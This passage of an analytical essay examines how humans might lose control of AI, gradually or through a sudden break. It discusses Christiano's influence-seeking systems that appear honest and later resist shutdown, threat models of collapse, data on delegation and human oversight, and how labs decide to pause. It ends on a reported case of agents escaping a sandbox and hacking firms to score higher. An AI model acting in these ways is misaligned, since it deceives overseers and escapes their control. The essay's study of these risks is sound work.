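Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with an earlier step in the drift argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and argue that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but slowly.

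In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products by people and businesses. Each has its own speed limits, so they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They foresee a world where AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025, but control stays mainly with people and organizations, and a growing share of human work consists of controlling AI. They reject the idea of a sudden takeoff in ability. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things much worse if AI does turn out to be a normal technology. They present this as a worldview and their median expectation, and attach no probabilities to it.

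Slow adoption is a weak objection to the drift view, which holds that control is lost slowly. Decades would give people time to respond, as Davidson says, but their skills could also disappear in that time. The claim about jobs matters more, because if firms need people to keep their AI systems useful and safe, then people stay necessary and much of Kulveit's argument fails. In the example of the ten firms, the gain of 20 from letting AI decide alone would shrink or vanish. But someone whose job is to approve a thousand AI decisions a day doesn't have much control over them. The claim about jobs answers the drift view only if the people in those jobs understand enough to overrule the AI and their employers let them.

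The authors have since changed their emphasis, but not their main claim. Their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stressed that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, and he denies that any milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

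By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were writing with more urgency. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and say that adapting will take "dramatic institutional change". They still think the pace at which people and organizations change will limit how fast society does. The 2025 essay had argued that staying in control did not require drastic intervention, but they now say that institutions need serious reform to go on serving their purpose. Kulveit could agree that institutions need reform, though he would ask who will reform them once they need people less.

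Narayanan has also moved some way towards the competition argument. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that nothing in the nature of AI forces it towards replacing all human labour, and that researchers could do much more to build systems that work alongside people. They think too much research now goes into full automation, partly because of economic incentives and partly because of the culture of computer science. On their account, somebody would have to act against those incentives to change the direction of research.

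## The view that slow erosion ends in a sudden break

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost almost a trillion dollars in value and rebounded within half an hour. Investigators traced the fall to one very large sell order, which automated high-frequency traders followed with more selling. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses this "Flash Crash" as a precedent for gradual loss of control. The market fell in minutes, but the order would probably have done much less damage without the move to automated trading, which had taken years.

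On the erosion-and-trigger view, slow change would use up the margin for error until people lost control of AI through an event they could once have survived. The space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in a similar way, breaking apart on an unusually cold morning after NASA had flown for years with damaged seals. The Flash Crash is a weaker precedent in one respect, because prices recovered almost at once. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why people couldn't also recover control of AI.

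### Why recovery might become impossible

Christiano explains this in the second half of *What failure looks like*. Training tries out many patterns of behaviour and keeps the ones that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would also score well, because doing good work is a good way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. It could be often, because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, and few goals match what its developers intended. But training changes systems gradually, so it might settle on good behaviour before a system is sophisticated enough to gain from seeking influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

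Influence-seeking AI systems would be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to get responsibility. Catching an influence-seeking system means outthinking it, and once people can't do that, they have to rely on other AI systems, which may be seeking influence too.

For years these systems earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice. Now and then one fails badly. An automated company might run off with the money, or a policing system might start seizing resources to stop people from shutting it down. People deal with each case. If they do this well, they may never see the medium-sized failure that might have persuaded them to pay for a larger reform.

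Eventually society reaches a point where it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. Before then, a system that misbehaved would lose its influence, because people would replace it. Past that point, good behaviour no longer serves the system's aims, even though they haven't changed, because it has more to gain from holding influence after such a failure than from keeping people's approval.

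Christiano expects the break to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, and the disruption puts others in situations unlike any they were trained on, so they fail too. Frightened people make further mistakes. The influence-seeking systems remain afterward and are too sophisticated to get rid of.

The shock here both starts the failures and reduces people's ability to recover from them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a country can recover only if it can run 40% of its essential services by hand. It can run 90% today, but this falls by 5 points a year, and a war would take away another 20 points while it lasted. A war in year 3 would leave the country at 55%, still able to recover, but the same war in year 7 would leave it at 35%, which is too low. Without a war, the country wouldn't fall below 40% until after year 10.

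Christiano also describes a version with no visible disaster. Military leaders give an order one day and find that their automated forces ignore it. They try to respond, but their response depends on the same systems. This version is closer to the drift view, since the order may only reveal that they lost control long before.

### Whether it takes a power-seeking AI

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how a sudden break could happen without any AI seeking influence. On her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up over time, "gradually weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Resilience here means society's ability to absorb a shock and correct itself. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, on which existential risk from superintelligent AI is the possibility of "abrupt large-scale events"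 that kill everyone or permanently reduce what humanity can achieve.

In the decisive case, a single AI extends its reach, unchecked, into every part of society. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each do limited damage, but the damage spreads. For instance, surveillance weakens democratic institutions, which then find it harder to deal with mass unemployment.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals have taken over badly secured household devices and use them to attack power grids, a little more skilfully each time. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents and causes continent-wide blackouts. Markets crash and people riot. Order is hard to restore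 because people no longer trust what they hear. Previously minor faults in AI systems spread through hospitals and communications, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Kasirzadeh writes that once society is fragile enough, "a modest perturbation could trigger cascading failures". But the blackout across three continents in her scenario is not modest. It would be a disaster in any year, so the scenario only weakly supports the idea that erosion is the main cause of the collapse. In her defence, the attack that causes the blackout is a result of the erosion, as the latest in a series that insecure devices made possible, so we can't neatly separate the trigger from the weakness.

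She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the world is now far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread fast, but not that the damage would be permanent. The catastrophe she describes is also broader than loss of control. It could happen even if people could switch off every AI system involved, because the blackouts, riots and wars would continue after the systems were off.

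Slow erosion may not need a trigger to end in catastrophe. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment that do far more damage together than they would separately. He argues only that this is plausible enough to study. He says the harms may "cause or constitute" a catastrophe. If they constitute one, no final shock is needed, and his account resembles the drift view.

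The labels can be confusing. *Why do we need social singularity?* classifies both Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's hypotheses as gradual scenarios, even though Kasirzadeh's ends in a sudden collapse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "decisive" for failures with a clear triggering event, though it also says that the vulnerability builds up beforehand.

### How a vulnerable state turns into a loss

The *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues, puts the trigger inside the AI system. It bases three grades of loss of control, called Deviation, Bounded and Strict, on a review of 130 works that contained 40 relevant scenarios. Only twelve scenarios were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate an economic cost. They drew the line between Deviation and Bounded at $1.4 billion, the inflation-adjusted loss at which a 2011 American government assessment counted a cyberattack on data as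 a national-level event. They classed eight scenarios as Bounded and four, all involving human extinction, as Strict. They classed none as Deviation, the grade that would cover a real case in which a coding system wiped a company's database against instructions.

The researchers used the same cost estimate for a scenario's severity and for how hard it would be to interrupt. Their chart therefore cannot show a loss of control that is low-cost at first but very hard to reverse, as a gradual loss might be for most of its course. They acknowledge that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", with no clear moment when control disappeared.

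According to the *Playbook*, people may create a "state of vulnerability" by granting AI systems more access to keep up with competitors, or an AI may exploit security flaws to get that access for itself. Stix and colleagues compare this state to a fully assembled bomb that still needs a spark to go off.

On this view, a malfunction triggers the sudden break. It can be either misalignment or a "pure malfunction" with no wrong aim behind it. An example of the second kind is early GPT models that, when asked about a certain rare string of letters, explained the word "distribute" instead. Such a fault is harmless in a chatbot, but an equally unexpected one in a system that runs a power grid might not be.

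Until a malfunction triggers it, loss of control is "suspended", perhaps because safeguards are working or by luck. Each change to a system's abilities, tasks or access changes the risk, so "every deployment is a roll of the dice". Stix and colleagues conclude that loss of control would very probably happen eventually unless people could keep it suspended indefinitely.

Misalignment doesn't fit the bomb comparison very well, though. Training could leave a model misaligned long before anyone gives it access to anything important. If so, the last grant of access would be enough to set off the loss, and it might look just like the earlier ones. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) starts from a similar case, in which a lab is using a capable AI system to do AI research and the system is already misaligned and inclined to hide it. A trigger in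 this broad sense can be a war, a technical fault or an ordinary permission, and people might not notice the permission.

### How much the trigger matters

Suppose a society is already vulnerable, and let *p* be the chance in any one year of a shock large enough to cause an unrecoverable failure. The chance of avoiding such a shock is 1 − *p* in one year and (1 − *p*)^*n* over *n* years, so the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

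| Yearly chance of a sufficient shock | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

If almost any shock would be enough to end human control, *p* is high and the bottom row applies. Preventing one particular war would then delay the loss of control by a few years at most, so the erosion would explain why it happened, with the war affecting only the timing. In the top row, a society could stay vulnerable for twenty years and still have a better than 80% chance of avoiding the shock. If the shock came anyway, it would explain much more of the loss of control.

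This also affects whether anyone decided the outcome. A general might order the cyberattack that starts the final cascade. He had options and authority, and the order has a date. But if a storm or a software fault would have started the same cascade within two years, humans would have lost control anyway. His order then fails the fourth condition for a decision, that the outcome would have been different without it. If only a rare shock could have caused the collapse, his order may well meet that condition, although he probably gave it to disable an enemy's power stations, without thinking about AI.

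The calculation doesn't show that one cause matters more than the other. If the chance of a break is 5% a year while the state is vulnerable, the risk over ten years is 40%. Halving the yearly chance lowers that risk to 22%, and leaving the vulnerable state after five years lowers it to 23%.

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same and that each year is independent of the last, and neither is likely. As resilience falls, smaller shocks are enough to cause a break, so *p* rises. If *p* starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point a year, the ten-year risk is about 43%, compared with 10% if it had stayed at 1%. Most of the risk in this example comes from the erosion, although a shock is still needed to cause the break.

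The vulnerable period could also be short. *Catastrophe through Chaos*, a January 2025 essay by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, describes such a case. In his scenario, at least three companies are within six months of one another, and their AI agents misbehave regularly but never badly enough to justify stopping. AI then goes from transforming the economy to superintelligence in six months to three years, and every problem gets worse at once. Even at 20% a year, the risk over three years would be only 49%, so catastrophe becomes the likely result only if *p* is very high. Hobbhahn seems to have a risk that high in mind, since he compares the period to a more extreme version of Cold War tensions combined with the messy start of the First World War.

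### Whether the view can fit any history

A critic could say that the erosion-and-trigger view fits any outcome. Every catastrophe follows some weakness and some last event, and if no catastrophe comes, a defender can say that the loss is still suspended. Stix and colleagues admit that people at the time would probably not know whether a loss was suspended, or why. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical threshold lies. Hobbhahn says it is really hard to predict which part of his "powder keg" would explode first, and he finds his own scenario unsatisfying.

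If a new model seized control of a country that hardly used AI, that would clearly count against the view, because no erosion would have been necessary. So would a case in which people's influence dwindled to nothing over fifty years without a trigger. But it would be much better to test the view before anyone loses control.

This view predicts that as people hand more work to AI, shocks of the same size will do more damage and take longer to repair, which can be tested before any break occurs. A group of hospitals could record how long they take to restore normal care after each AI outage. If that time held steady or fell over ten years while AI took on much more of the work, that would be evidence against erosion in those hospitals. A steady rise would support the view, but it wouldn't show that recovery ever becomes impossible.

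Christiano's version could be true even if this test gave good results, because influence-seeking systems would help with repairs while people could still replace them. A drill in which staff switch the AI off and run the hospital themselves would be more informative, since the result would not depend on the AI's good behaviour. If drills kept succeeding as automation spread, it would be hard to argue that people were losing the ability to recover. The drills would have to be large, however, because a hospital that manages for a day without its AI may still rely on automated power, banking and telephone systems that could fail at the same time.

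## How much work and authority has already passed to AI

A hospital could measure fairly directly how much control people still have by switching its AI off in a drill. Most published figures measure something easier, such as how much code AI writes or how long an AI agent works before it stops. Their implications for control depend on whether they concern work AI does, decisions it makes without prior approval, or decisions people could no longer take back from it.

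Suppose a shop uses an AI system to handle refunds. At first the system drafts each refund and a clerk decides whether to approve it. Later the system approves and pays refunds of up to $200 by itself, but the clerk reads through the list on Fridays and can still correct mistakes or turn the system off. Ten years later, the clerk has retired and nobody else in the shop knows the refund rules. The owner would then find it very hard to stop using AI for refunds, though she can still reverse individual ones.

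### Code and research

Companies have counted AI's share of the work most carefully in software. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. Engineers still had to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, but the software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. They were guessing about their own work, and "assisted" could cover very different amounts of help.

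Six months after Pichai's statement, Google DeepMind wrote in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The two figures may count code differently, but they are compatible, because AI may write most of the code while completing only about one change in eight by itself. For example, an engineer who tells an agent what to build, rejects its first attempt and accepts its second has written no code but has made most of the decisions. Google DeepMind also found no significant speed-up in its AI research as a whole.

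By mid-August 2026, the AI agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. This measures running time, not discoveries or productivity, as Popular AI pointed out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026), so an agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds a full day to the total.

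According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set research priorities and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". If so, the people the decision view depends on are still in place. The company also found that choosing what to do, or whether to continue, made up a very small share of the agents' output. This is weaker evidence of human control than it seems, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, and an agent could make a major decision, such as ending a project, in very few tokens.

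Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November, OpenAI's agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running a model after its training). Checking training runs is one way people find out that something has gone wrong with a model, so the agents are doing well at a job that is partly oversight.

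Anthropic may have gone further, but outsiders have little evidence to judge by. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research there. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found a possible doubling of the pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

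### How much people could delegate

METR also estimates how long a task AI can handle. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In METR's original data, for 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled around every seven months.

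A model with a 27-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task of that length, which doesn't mean that someone can safely leave it alone for 27 hours. If a project consists of five such tasks in a row, the model will get through all five only about 3% of the time unless somebody catches its mistakes along the way. Whether people can delegate long tasks therefore depends a good deal on how easily they can check the results.

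The measurements are also rougher for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of METR's trend hard to interpret. It matters less for the recent part, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with length above 30 minutes.

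The models also do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Newsroom America noted that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmarks of this kind with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. He used a stricter standard, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September. This was 133 times OpenAI's own figure of roughly 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of roughly 9. The comparison is a little unfair because the companies' figures did not come from those models. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. His critics have suggested that some tasks inside companies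 may be impossible for anyone, which would also lower the companies' figures.

OpenAI's agents can finish nearly half of its two-to-four-hour tasks, but if the company wants them to succeed four times out of five, it has to give them tasks of a few minutes. A firm that can easily check results can delegate much more than one that can't tolerate a mistake. For now, this probably keeps people involved in a lot of work that they could hand over, judging by METR's headline number.

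### Acting without approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can let it act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code take all actions without asking in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

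Experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping Claude Code during about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop.) The two trends are compatible because someone who approves each step has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. In terms of the definition of loss of control, these users have given up some of their ability to prevent individual actions but can still constrain and revert them. That could even improve their control if approving every trivial step had made them stop paying attention. But an interruption helps only if it comes before the action is complete, so the same habit would be much riskier with an agent that sends payments.

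It isn't clear how much experience itself changes how people oversee a coding agent. Anthropic's comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to start about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have trusted it more from the beginning, and people who disliked it may have given up. Anthropic also mentions that some users may always have wanted to give the agent more independence but took time to find the setting. Outside software, a Utah pilot loosens doctors' checks on an AI's acne prescriptions in planned stages rather than through habit.

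Users who still see requests approve about 93% of them, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. We can't tell from this figure whether they read the requests. If 93% of requests are sensible, a careful user would have the same approval rate as one who rejects 7% at random. To tell them apart, we would need to know how often people approve requests they should have refused.

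Claude Code also works for longer without stopping. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so nearly all of the change was in a very small number of long jobs.

Turn length increased smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic took this as a sign that people give its models less freedom than the models could handle. If that is right, delegation could keep growing for some time even if AI stopped improving. This fits the drift view fairly well, since no model release or meeting would mark the change. The trend doesn't show that the extra freedom leads to a loss of control, and a turn may also be long because the agent is slow or stuck.

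### Actions that people can't undo

In the same study, Anthropic looked at nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer). These figures are estimates, because Claude classified the actions from the part of each request that was visible to it.

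A share of 0.8% is about 8,000 actions in the sample, and one bad action may be enough to cause harm, as with some of the unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic reported in October 2026. A more serious difficulty is that actions that are reversible one at a time may not be reversible together. An engineer can undo any single change to a program, but if agents have made ten thousand changes, each relying on earlier ones, undoing the third may break the rest, and there may be nobody who understands the program well enough to repair it. Anthropic's figure counts individual actions, such as a refund in the shop, but doesn't measure how much the shop depends on the system. Nobody seems to have a comparable figure for dependence, which is the evidence the drift view most needs.

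### Handing over judgement

People also let AI influence decisions they still formally make themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act against their values. After a filter removed purely technical conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest, and the researchers checked its grading against human labels. David Duvenaud co-wrote both this paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

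| What the conversation could distort | Mild cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 60 | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 70 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | About 1 in 50 | About 1 in 6,000 |

A case counted as severe for beliefs if, for instance, Claude confirmed a user's self-diagnosis of a rare disease without caveats. For actions, the most common pattern was Claude writing a complete script for a personal decision, such as a message to a partner. Rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

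Claude didn't generally push people into this. According to Anthropic's summary, users asked what to do or write and usually accepted the answer with little resistance. They gave these conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. Users who seemed to have acted on the advice were less pleased, and some wrote that they regretted it instantly. But those who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations well.

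Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users chose to rate, but Anthropic can't say whether people's behaviour changed or just the mix of people giving ratings. The study measures the potential for harm and has little evidence of what happened afterwards. Someone who sends an AI-written message to an ex can still stop using the app, so the study is much better evidence that people willingly give up judgement than that they can't get it back.

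### Over-reliance and lost skill

Researchers can plant errors in an AI's advice to measure how often people catch them, which approval rates don't show. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. They had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were right only 46% of the time.

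Training people to use AI may not stop them from following its bad advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan on six written cases. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors who saw AI advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for doctors who saw only correct advice. The study had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from correct advice raising the second group's scores. Results from six written cases also may not carry over to a working clinic.

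People who stay alert but lose the skill to do the work themselves may still be unable to take it back from AI. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025) compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

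That is a large fall, but AI may not have caused all of it. The study was observational, so the patients or working conditions may have changed between the two periods. The centres also did 734 procedures with AI in the later period, bringing the total to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, still below the earlier rate without it. Either AI made up for only part of the lost skill, or something else had made adenomas harder to find or less common. The researchers didn't test whether the doctors' detection rate recovered after a few months without AI, which would matter more for control than the size of the fall.

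## How a frontier lab would actually decide whether to pause

The decision view is right only if some people in a frontier lab can stop a model and sometimes will. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to hold something like this view. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether the company that built it is willing to restrain it at signs of trouble, or is made to. But a lab has thousands of employees with different jobs, and it isn't obvious what it means for all of them together to be willing. Researchers who study organizations have several theories of how such a group reaches a decision, which differ on who would meet, which options they would consider and what would happen if nobody acted.

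### Allison's three models

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 three times, each time with a different model. The rational-actor model treats a government as one sensible person who has goals, compares the options and picks the best. The organizational-process model treats it as a loose collection of departments whose routines produce most of what it does. In the governmental-politics model, officials with different jobs and different amounts of power bargain with one another, and the result may be something none of them wanted.

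The models explain different facts about the crisis. The Soviet Union shipped its missiles to Cuba in secret, but its crews built the launch sites without camouflage, in the same layout they used at home, and American analysts recognized them in aerial photographs. That would be a strange choice for a single rational actor, but it makes sense if the crews were following their usual procedures.

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on 1 October. In mid-September its testers find that the model hides its mistakes in 3% of long tasks. The model may be misaligned, or the test may be faulty. A rival is about two months behind.

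The rational-actor model treats the lab as a single decision-maker that weighs the costs of releasing an AI model, delaying it or scrapping it. In a made-up example, releasing a misaligned model would cost the lab $20 billion, while a month's delay would cost $1 billion and catch a real fault 80% of the time. If the chance of a real fault is 10%, the delay saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × $20 billion, or $1.6 billion, so the lab waits. If the chance is 5%, the delay saves only $0.8 billion, so the lab releases the model. The break-even chance is 6.25%, and nobody could estimate the chance that precisely from one ambiguous test. Even at 10%, the lab would release the model if half of the $20 billion in harm fell on other people and it counted only its own losses, or if a close rival pushed the cost of delay up to $2 billion.

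If the lab runs on routines, people meet to review the release on a date set months before. The testers fill in a standard form, and the reviewers check whether each score passes. They consider the options for which the lab has a procedure, such as releasing the model with extra monitoring. If the form has no line for hidden mistakes, the finding may not come up at all. When nobody acts, the lab follows its default rule. Under most launch calendars the model comes out on 1 October, but a lab could instead require someone to sign off before any model comes out.

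When a lab's leaders bargain over a pause, it matters who calls the meeting, because that person frames the question. The head of safety would ask whether the evidence is good enough to release the model, and the head of product would ask whether it is bad enough to miss the date. They might settle on a two-week delay and a release to selected customers, which would annoy the sales team without giving the safety team enough time to find the fault. The chief executive in *AI 2027* steers his committee towards this kind of compromise. The launch goes ahead if nobody objects, and anyone who wants to stop it has to use up favours and take the blame if the alarm turns out to be false.

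### The garbage can

All three of Allison's models assume that people are at least trying to settle the question in front of them. Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen dropped this assumption in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), which describes what they called organized anarchies, with universities as the main example. Their members lack clear or consistent goals, have a poor understanding of how their work produces its results, and move in and out of decisions as their time allows.

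In these organizations, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice arrive more or less independently. An occasion for choice, such as a launch review, is like a bin into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have. The outcome depends a lot on what else is going on that week. People with a favourite solution also look for problems to attach it to. At the imaginary lab, a team that has spent a year building a monitoring tool would probably suggest monitoring as the answer to the hidden mistakes, as it would for most other faults.

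Cohen, March and Olsen distinguished three ways people make a choice. In a decision by resolution, they work on the problem until they solve it. In a decision "by oversight", they choose quickly without considering the relevant problem, because it is attached to some other choice. In a decision "by flight", the problem holds up the choice for some time and then becomes attached to another choice, so people can decide without having solved it.

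In the model, each problem needs a certain amount of energy, and people can make a choice once they have spent at least as much energy on it as all the problems attached to it need. Suppose the hidden mistakes need 20 units of energy and the review team can supply 5 a week.

| How the lab approves the launch | Work needed at that point | Work done | Time taken | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
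| Resolution | 20 | 20 | Four weeks, so it misses 1 October | Settled |
| Oversight | 0, because the evidence is with another committee | 0 | None | Nobody at the review considers it |
| Flight | 0, because the evidence moves to a review of the next model | 10 | Two weeks | Still open |

On the calendar, flight looks the same as a careful two-week review. It can happen without anyone at the lab being reckless or dishonest. Moving the evidence to a review of the next model could even sound responsible, since reviewers might have more time and better tools then.

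Cohen, March and Olsen simulated this on a computer, with ten participants, ten choices and twenty problems, under many different rules about who could take part in what. Resolution was usually not the most common way of deciding. Important choices were less likely to solve problems than unimportant ones, and the simulated organizations made them mostly by oversight and flight. Oversight and flight became more frequent when the participants had more to deal with.

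This last result is relevant to the scenario in Marius Hobbhahn's *Catastrophe through Chaos*, where companies race and AI agents misbehave. Hobbhahn had earlier expected something closer to Christiano's account of failure, but he came to think that if AI ended in catastrophe, it would be hard to point to any one thing that had gone wrong. He calls this his median scenario for a catastrophe, which doesn't mean he expects one. The people in charge would face security threats, rival companies, worried governments and doubtful test results at once. In garbage-can terms, they would be badly overloaded, and they might never settle a piece of ambiguous evidence that a review could have settled in a quiet year.

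Hobbhahn's scenario therefore fits poorly with the decision view, even though it contains many decisions. A lab in that scenario could hold a release review every month, with real authority and options, and the evidence of misalignment could come up at a different meeting every time.

### Objections to the models

Stephen Krasner objected in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that explaining decisions by bargaining and routines understates presidents' responsibility, because presidents choose their senior officials and decide which of them to listen to. The same objection applies when a chief executive appoints the head of safety, sets the launch date and can overrule the review.

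Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond made a more technical attack in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992). They argued that Allison's rational-actor model is too simple because it leaves out much of rational-choice theory, including how each side plans around what the other will do. They also denied that simple routines must produce crude or predictable behaviour. A chess program follows fixed rules and can still surprise its programmer, and an organization can combine many limited routines to do what none of its members could do alone. They complained that the bargaining model includes so many factors that hardly anything definite follows from it, yet neglects the fact that some of the players are the others' bosses.

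The point about rivals changes the example, because the imaginary lab treated its two-month lead as fixed. The rival is also deciding how fast to go, and if it slows down when the lab does, a delay would shrink the lead by less. The point about routines suggests that a well-designed release process could handle ambiguous evidence better than a brilliant chief executive would, for example by requiring a second test whenever the first is unclear.

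In *Recycling the Garbage Can* (2001), Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts reran the garbage can simulation and found that the simulated participants moved from choice to choice in lockstep, unlike the fluid, half-accidental process that Cohen, March and Olsen had described in words. They concluded that the simulation and the theory were incompatible. The finding that important choices rarely solve problems is therefore a result about an unusual simulation, and we shouldn't put much weight on it. The ideas of oversight and flight don't depend on the simulation, but they are hard to test because almost any messy decision can be made to fit them afterwards.

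A frontier lab also differs from a university because it has a chief executive who can end an argument, and it needs to ship products. But nobody fully understands how training produces a model's behaviour, a lab that wants to be both safe and first has conflicting goals, and staff move between teams at short notice. Its decision-making is probably more orderly than a philosophy department's but less orderly than an army's.

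### What the labs stopped in 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic held something back several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a security test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that the pause covered some of OpenAI's training and lasted two weeks.

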